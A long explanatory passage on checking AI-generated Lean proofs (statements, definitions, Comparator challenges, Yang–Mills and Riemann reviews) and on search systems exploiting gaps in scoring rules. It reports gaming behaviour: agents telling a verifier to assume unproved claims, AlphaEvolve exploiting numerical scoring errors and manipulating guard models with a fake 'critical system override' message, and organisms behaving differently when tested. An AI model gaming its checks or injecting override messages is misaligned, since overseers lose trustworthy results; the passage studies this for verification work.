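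A short statement can depend on long definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom recently had an AI system prove it in Lean. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them contain the relevant definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

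The axioms take the least time to review. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and ordinary proofs use at most three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from anything nonempty. The third makes related objects equal in a quotient, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. If a proof uses any other axiom, the reviewer needs to find out why.

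### Flyspeck and the hostile auditor

Kepler's conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that depended on long computer calculations. After several years, the journal's referees were 99% certain that the proof was right but couldn't check all of it. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that consistency and reliability matter most in mathematics, and 99% certainty was not enough. He started the Flyspeck project, which finished a formal proof in 2014 using two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

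The formal statement is about the centers of spheres of radius 1, so any two centers are at least 2 apart. For every such set of centers there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a ball of radius *r* around the origin contains at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

of them. Dividing by *r*³ gives the share of the ball that the spheres fill, which is at most π/√18, or about 74%, plus *c*/*r*. The extra term allows for effects at the ball's surface and vanishes as the ball grows.

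A reader needs to know only what distance, a ball and counting mean, but the order of the quantifiers still matters. If *c* could depend on *r*, the statement would be trivial, because each ball contains finitely many centers and a large enough *c* would make it true.

Mark Adams, who worked on Flyspeck, set out how to audit such a proof in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016). An auditor reruns the proof, examines the definitions, looks for added axioms and checks that the software displays statements as it stores them. Adams wants the auditor to assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent mistake is improbable. This is a sensible default now that AI agents write formal proofs, since some agents have told a verifier to assume what they couldn't prove. It seemed a little paranoid when mathematicians wrote them, spending years on one theorem.

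Flyspeck also had a weak point that a reader of the final statement would not have seen. The project classified a large family of graphs in Isabelle, then translated the result by hand into HOL Light, where the main proof used it as an assumption. Neither system could check that the two statements meant the same thing. Hales and the other members of the project considered this translation their greatest vulnerability to error.

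### Testing definitions with known results

In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. About a dozen people contributed to the Lean proof, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Scholze was always available online to answer their questions, so the team could ask him what he meant. They finished in July 2022.

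The theorem's conclusion is that certain groups, called Ext groups, are zero. Ext groups measure, roughly, how many ways there are to combine two objects into a larger one. If the team had mistakenly defined Ext so that it was always zero, the theorem would have been trivial. This mistake would be hard to catch by reading the definition, which depends on a lot of recent and abstract theory.

The team therefore proved known results about its main definitions and collected them in a folder of examples. For instance, the first Ext group of the two-element group with the integers is known to have two elements, so a definition that gives zero there must be wrong. A mathematician can judge such an example without understanding how the Lean definition works. *Formal Conjectures* uses small test lemmas for the same purpose. Such examples are most useful when chosen to catch a particular error, such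 as a definition that makes every Ext group zero.

### When the proof is evidence for the statement

A finished proof can be evidence that its statement is right, because it rules out any mistake that would make the statement false. For example, Buzzard's post includes a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Nobody can prove this version, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false.

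According to Xena, the proof itself is by far the best evidence available that the definitions used in the classification of finite simple groups are correct. The list includes 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no family, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked their definitions in Tau Ceti. If one of those definitions described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

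This reasoning can rule out definitions that are too narrow, but not ones that are too broad. If the theorem claims that every finite simple group is on the list, extra entries make it easier to prove. A definition so broad that it covered every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. Someone still has to check that each entry is narrow enough, perhaps by proving that each sporadic group has the right number of elements.

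Independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 of the published papers behind the classification. The article also describes a May 2026 project in which Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. A textbook is much harder to review than a single theorem of the same length, because every definition and theorem in it is part of the claim.

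Sometimes reviewers find that the Lean code is correct but proves something else. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the Lean code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume too much. (Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, which is exactly the kind of mistake that Lean catches.)

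A correct Lean theorem also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of a Navier–Stokes breakdown does not follow the written one. An AI system translating a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace it, and Lean will accept any valid proof. Such a mismatch wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem, but people who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves.

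Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their result is about methods that would work for every text, so it doesn't prevent experts from settling what a particular theorem means, though they sometimes need a committee to do so.

### Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory describes the fields behind three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists had calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that the quantum version exists as a consistent mathematical object. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems requires that proof, along with a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for any disturbance of the vacuum.

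In the blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), the physicist who writes 4 gravitons explains why they had not expected AI to solve the Yang-Mills problem soon. The field had seemed full of competing assumptions, and one expert might be convinced they had solved the problem while another found the solution totally unsatisfactory. Part of the task was therefore to persuade people that a particular approach answered the question.

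OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in late October 2026, but at first gave it only to a committee of five physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official problem description with Edward Witten. Lean had already checked the proof, so the committee concentrated on what it proved. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in a statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the informal one.

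They planned to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The Lean proof went online on November 10, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Lausson reported.

In its fourth statement, on November 25, the committee reported that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed. They didn't specify in the statement which property the original theorem lacked.

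Such a gap can arise because the general axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy don't single out Yang–Mills. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies them too, so a theorem claiming only that some theory meets the axioms would be far too weak. The official problem description therefore also requires features specific to Yang–Mills, including the right behavior at short distances. OpenAI's theorem was presumably much closer to the official problem than this example, since the committee considered it only a bit too weak.

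The theorem had more than a thousand pages of argument behind it, so it didn't look suspiciously easy. This kind of fault is also hard to repair in an existence theorem without reading the proof. A reader who knows only that some theory with certain properties exists can conclude only what follows from those properties. To test whether the constructed theory really is Yang–Mills, someone has to examine the construction in the proof. Here the construction was better than the theorem required, just as IronFleet's code was better than its specification.

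Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reports that the committee members used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code and acknowledged that their understanding was incomplete. If Astra misinterpreted something in the same way as the system that wrote the proof, its explanations could have hidden the error. The tests the physicists formulated are better evidence, provided the physicists drew on their own knowledge of the theory.

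Antipov also lists what the proof leaves open. The mass gap is still unproved, and the proof doesn't show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. A common way to construct a theory in infinite space is to start with a finite box and let it grow. Without uniqueness, different ways of growing the box might lead to different theories.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to review. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it in two lines. In ordinary notation, it claims that for every complex number *s*, if

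- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
- *s* ≠ 1,

then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the known "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formula has *n* + 1 because *n* can be 0. The third condition is a precaution, because the zeta function, ζ, is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics and Lean assigns it a junk value there. That value isn't zero, so the condition makes no difference.

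Only ζ itself needs more thought. Mathlib defines it through integrals that many readers wouldn't recognize, but they don't have to. Mathlib also has a proof that

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …

whenever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and another that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis shows that, apart from its value at 1, only one function has both properties. A reviewer who accepts these two results can ignore the definition. This is better than a set of examples, which can leave room for a wrong definition that happens to pass them all. Yang–Mills theory has no equally short and widely accepted description that would identify it.

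Even the statement of the Riemann hypothesis depends on many other declarations. The exported file with the trusted statements, which include four related theorems, has 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. But the trusted file imports only Mathlib. People had used and checked Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers and integrals for years before anyone had a proof to submit, so nobody could have adjusted them to make this proof work.

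On November 21, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines.

### What Comparator can and can't check

Nobody read those 17 million lines to make sure that they proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Comparator, the program that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, did the comparison. To use it, someone writes a "challenge" file, which contains the trusted statement and a placeholder instead of a proof. Comparator then checks that the submission

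1. has a theorem with exactly the same statement,
2. leaves every definition used in that statement unchanged,
3. uses only permitted axioms, and
4. has a proof that the kernel accepts.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote the challenge file themselves. A second program, con-leche, ran its own implementation of the comparison and got the same result. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered.

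These tools automate nearly all of the review except its starting point, which is the trusted statement.

| Fault | Does Comparator detect it? |
|---|---|
| The submission changes the meaning of "zeta function" | Yes |
| The proof relies on an extra axiom | Yes |
| The submission proves a weaker theorem than the challenge | Yes |
| The challenge is weaker than the announced theorem | No |
| The challenge omits a condition | No |
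| A library definition has the wrong meaning | No |

It therefore matters who writes the challenge. The Lean file for Lech's conjecture is one of the Comparator challenges that OpenAI published with its papers. A proof that passes it establishes the corollary, but Comparator does not check whether the corollary matches what the paper announced. The Yang–Mills theorem had the same problem at first, because OpenAI had chosen the test of its own claim.

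When a theorem needs definitions that aren't in Mathlib, the challenge has to include them. Comparator could confirm that Axiom's proof left the 5,600 lines of definitions unchanged, but not that they describe the right groups.

### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took its AI agents 11 days. By November 9, Anthropic's researchers could do the same in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. Axiom announced four large formalizations in quick succession that month, including the classification and a huge open-source textbook of algebraic geometry. The speed at which people can read the definitions has not increased at the same rate.

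Nobody has published a systematic record of how long these reviews take, but the known cases differ greatly. The Riemann hypothesis review took about a day, mostly computer time. For Yang–Mills, five leading physicists took about two weeks from the announcement to review one theorem. As of mid-November, people had not yet done all the checks that Buzzard recommends on many of OpenAI's 290 Lean files, though Buzzard had no reason to think the files would fail. If a Lean expert needed two hours for each statement, all 290 would take more than fourteen working weeks, and some would need new definitions that take far longer.

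Reviewers can also lack the hardware to compile the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims until he could see the code compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland published an exported copy of the proof that others can check without building it. The fastest checker takes under four minutes on a large machine but needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

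Shared libraries of definitions, which Pollack recommended, can reduce how much reviewers have to read, but only if people check the definitions before others build on them. Mathlib grows slowly because people review its contents, while AI systems can extend a library like Tau Ceti much faster than anyone can read it.

Another option is to delay publication until reviewers have worked out what a theorem means. Douglas and colleagues argue that the Yang–Mills review showed the value of a short, fixed hold, because the proof could come out with an account of what it does and does not establish. Other researchers had criticized the committee for withholding the proof, which also excluded experts who might have found the weakness sooner. The committee conceded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and that physicists need to discuss the matter openly first. On November 25 it released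 all its remaining material from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

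## Machine-made designs and programs that exploit missing constraints

The Yang–Mills physicists spent weeks working out what one theorem meant. By contrast, a program that searches for a circuit, a robot or a software patch may try thousands of candidates, and usually nobody looks at any of them until the search is over. During the search, a scoring program determines which candidates survive, so the scoring rule serves as the specification.

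Many of the best-known cases come from evolutionary search, in which a program scores a set of random candidates, keeps the better ones, and makes the next generation by copying them with small random changes. This procedure favors designs that an engineer would find sensible only if those designs score higher.

### An evolved circuit and an evolved radio

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit, run on a real reconfigurable chip instead of in simulation. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search could use 100 logic cells but no clock. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.

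Each circuit heard five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. If *i* is the total output voltage measured during a burst, the score was

score = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ were almost equal, and the slight difference closed a loophole. When Thompson set both to 1, the search never improved on a plain connection from input to output, which earned a small positive score because the measuring equipment treated the two tones slightly differently.

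After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. Thompson found only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that designers of digital circuits normally try to exclude.

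The score didn't require the circuit to work anywhere else. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it evolved and made occasional errors outside it. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Retellings tend to be more dramatic. Lehman, Clune and colleagues write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that the circuit had evolved to work only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

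Thompson had deliberately left out the usual design rules so that evolution could use whatever the silicon could do. For circuits that have to work on other chips and in other conditions, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

Bird and Layzell (2002) describe a clearer mismatch in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. Some of the evolved circuits instead amplified radio waves from a nearby computer, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna. The score measured the signal but not its origin. The search benefited from physical effects that the score did not account for, much as an attacker can benefit from effects that a verified system's model leaves out.

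### Ninety stories without a denominator

Lehman and colleagues collected cases like these by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The stories are first-hand accounts, and the people who submitted them became co-authors, so each story is probably fairly reliable.

The 90 stories can't be used to calculate an error rate, though, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. They could come from 180 experiments that went wrong half the time or from 90,000 that went wrong once in a thousand. Some of the stories aren't about loopholes. In one, a search returned a program with fewer rules than its task seemed to need. The researchers suspected a cheat, tested every possible case and found that the program was correct.

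The collection is more useful as a guide to what people forget to specify.

| Goal | What the search returned | What the score left out |
|---|---|---|
| A good lens system | A design twice as good as earlier ones, with a lens over 20 meters thick | Lenses must have a practical size |
| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | Atoms can't overlap |
| Gentle braking for a landing aircraft | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | The calculation must handle large forces |
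| A repaired sorting program | A program that always returns an empty list | The output must contain the input's elements |

The last case involves the order-only sorting specification again, this time in a test suite that MIT Lincoln Labs had written and was using to evaluate the repair program GenProg. The tests checked only whether the output was in order.

### A jumping contest

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, to jump as high as possible, and scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes a tall tower that never moved. The tower's center of gravity was high from the start, and the score didn't require the height to come from a jump.

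Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, but Krcah saw from their movements that this was not the breakthrough it had seemed. They had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air, and this scored well because the new score measured the height of only one block.

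A better score would find the lowest block at every moment and take the greatest height that this lowest point reaches:

score = max over times *t* of (min over blocks *b* of the height of *b* at time *t*).

The tower still gets zero, and the falling pole gets credit only for the small gap beneath it while its whole body is in the air. This score still depends on the simulator working correctly. In earlier experiments by Karl Sims, creatures learned to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. The formula would give that a high score.

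Other repairs in the collection had mixed results. After physicists changed their energy model to keep carbon atoms apart, the next search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, needed three attempts at a repair. He wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent.

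1. The test always used the same inputs. Organisms evolved to recognize them and stop replicating during the test.
2. Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing.
3. Ofria tracked replication in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked.

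The third repair closed the gap because it measured what Ofria cared about in the place where it happened, with no separate test in which an organism could behave differently. Krcah's second score, by contrast, replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another.

These examples don't show how often repairs succeed. A loophole closed at the first attempt makes a duller story than one that remains after two repairs, so the collection may make repair look harder than it usually is. But researchers may be less willing to submit projects they abandoned, which would make repair look easier.

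### Patches that pass every test

GenProg, an automatic program repair tool, takes a faulty program and a set of tests and evolves changes to the code until every test passes. Le Goues and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

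| Result for GenProg | Bugs, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Reported as fixed | 55 |
| At least one patch gives the right output on every test | 18 |
| At least one patch is correct | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from errors in the software that ran the tests. Some scripts, for example, checked only that the program had exited normally, not that its output was right. The number then fell from 18 to 2 because the tests covered too few cases. Patches that did pass every test were still wrong for 16 of 18 bugs, or 89%.

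Most of the reported patches only removed functionality. Deleting a feature also deletes its bugs, and the tests don't detect the loss if none of them uses the feature. Qi and colleagues built a repair program that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Nobody would have submitted most of these patches to a collection of surprising stories, because a deleted feature is much less memorable than a somersaulting pole and can look like an ordinary bug fix. Anecdotes therefore probably overstate how often a search does something bizarre and understate how often it returns an unremarkable wrong answer.

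Today's coding agents do much better, though the tests used to check them still let wrong patches through. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches from three AI tools for real issues in Python projects. They found that 7.8% of the patches were counted as correct even though they failed tests that the projects' developers had written but the benchmark didn't run. Of the patches that passed the benchmark, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. The researchers judged 28.6% of these, or about 8% of all passing patches, to be certainly wrong.

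In the SWE-PROOF study, described earlier, AI auditors found faults in almost a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests, a larger share. The two studies used different tools and standards of proof, so the higher share doesn't mean that agents got worse.

Most language-model patches that pass their tests now survive an audit, whereas almost none of GenProg's did. Better programming skill explains part of the difference, but language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what software is for, while GenProg had only the tests. GenProg is therefore a closer match for a solver that knows nothing about people, and its record is a warning about relying on ordinary test suites to specify tasks for such a solver.

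### Loopholes in mathematical scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also evolves programs, but a language model writes the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring program instead of finding genuine solutions.

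One problem is to find a function *f* that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The overlap at shift *t* is

*A*(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x*,

and the score is the smallest value of *A*(*t*) for *t* between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the integral of |*f*|. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. The system always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score. A function with narrow spikes, for example, can look much larger at a few sampled points than it is on average. The fault was easy to recognize because any score above the proven limit of 0.411 had to be false, although a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a new record.

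Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, a setup that had improved the known bounds on similar problems. The overlap of such a function changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width. If the width divides 1 evenly, the smallest overlap therefore occurs at one of finitely many shifts, and the program can calculate the overlap at each one exactly, as a finite sum, without estimating. This rules out every trick that relies on integration errors.

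Exact calculation can be too slow to use throughout a search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) searches for a bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. It uses fast, approximate arithmetic during the search and checks only the final answer exactly. The final check rounds the solution to fractions and replaces each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that the error can't make the bound look better than it is. A false record can still waste time during the search, but it won't pass the final check.

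*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a way to rank singularities, points where a shape isn't smooth. The rank should fall at each step of a procedure for removing them. Early candidates exploited a loophole by using signals that changed with time, such as the number of new pieces the procedure had created. That number keeps changing whether or not the shape gets simpler. The fix was to require that identical inputs always give identical ranks.

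Clear instructions did not make up for incomplete scoring in one experiment with AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues gave it a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an *n* × *n* grid with rectangles. They told it to find a method that works for every *n*, but scored it only on values of *n* that are perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for those values, but when the researchers tested one of the programs on other values, its results were inconsistent.

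In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model with access to the answer. It learned to phrase questions so that the model sometimes revealed the function. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model's answers to "yes" and "no". This seemed to work better, but the model often answered hard questions wrongly, so the final program was less reliable than they had hoped.

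### Filters and false rejections

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many of the problems require an exact formula for a number defined, for instance, by an integral. The checker compares the formula's value with a reference value, usually to 20 digits.

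A solver could pass this comparison by typing in the 20 digits. Rules about the form of the answer don't easily prevent this, because they have to allow fractions, and 20 digits divided by a power of ten is a fraction. A language model therefore inspects each answer for hard-coded constants and forbidden operations, such as numerical integration. The problem statement also shows at most five significant figures, to discourage solvers from adjusting a formula until it fits. This is a weak defense, because a solver with a computer can often calculate more digits from the definition in the problem. If a formula passes, Wang and colleagues treat it as a high-confidence conjecture, not a theorem.

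A checker can also reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems has a specially written verifier for each problem. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers, in words quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives a simple example. An AI agent had to calculate (1 − *e*^(−2.99)) × 0.7 to six decimal places and correctly answered 0.664799. The verifier's expected answer was 0.664815, so the agent received no credit.

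When a checker rejects right answers, a search can turn to wrong ones that the checker accepts. Georgiev and colleagues observed this with a logic puzzle about three guards, some of whom may lie, and three doors, one of which hides $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always lead to the $110 if the guards followed their rules, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began to manipulate the guards, and it finally earned the full $110 every time by sending a message announcing a "critical system override" that required truthful answers.

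The incentive to exploit missing constraints is strongest when a problem has no right answer. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the creators of FrontierMath: Open Problems estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. Any answer that a verifier accepts for one of those problems must be wrong.
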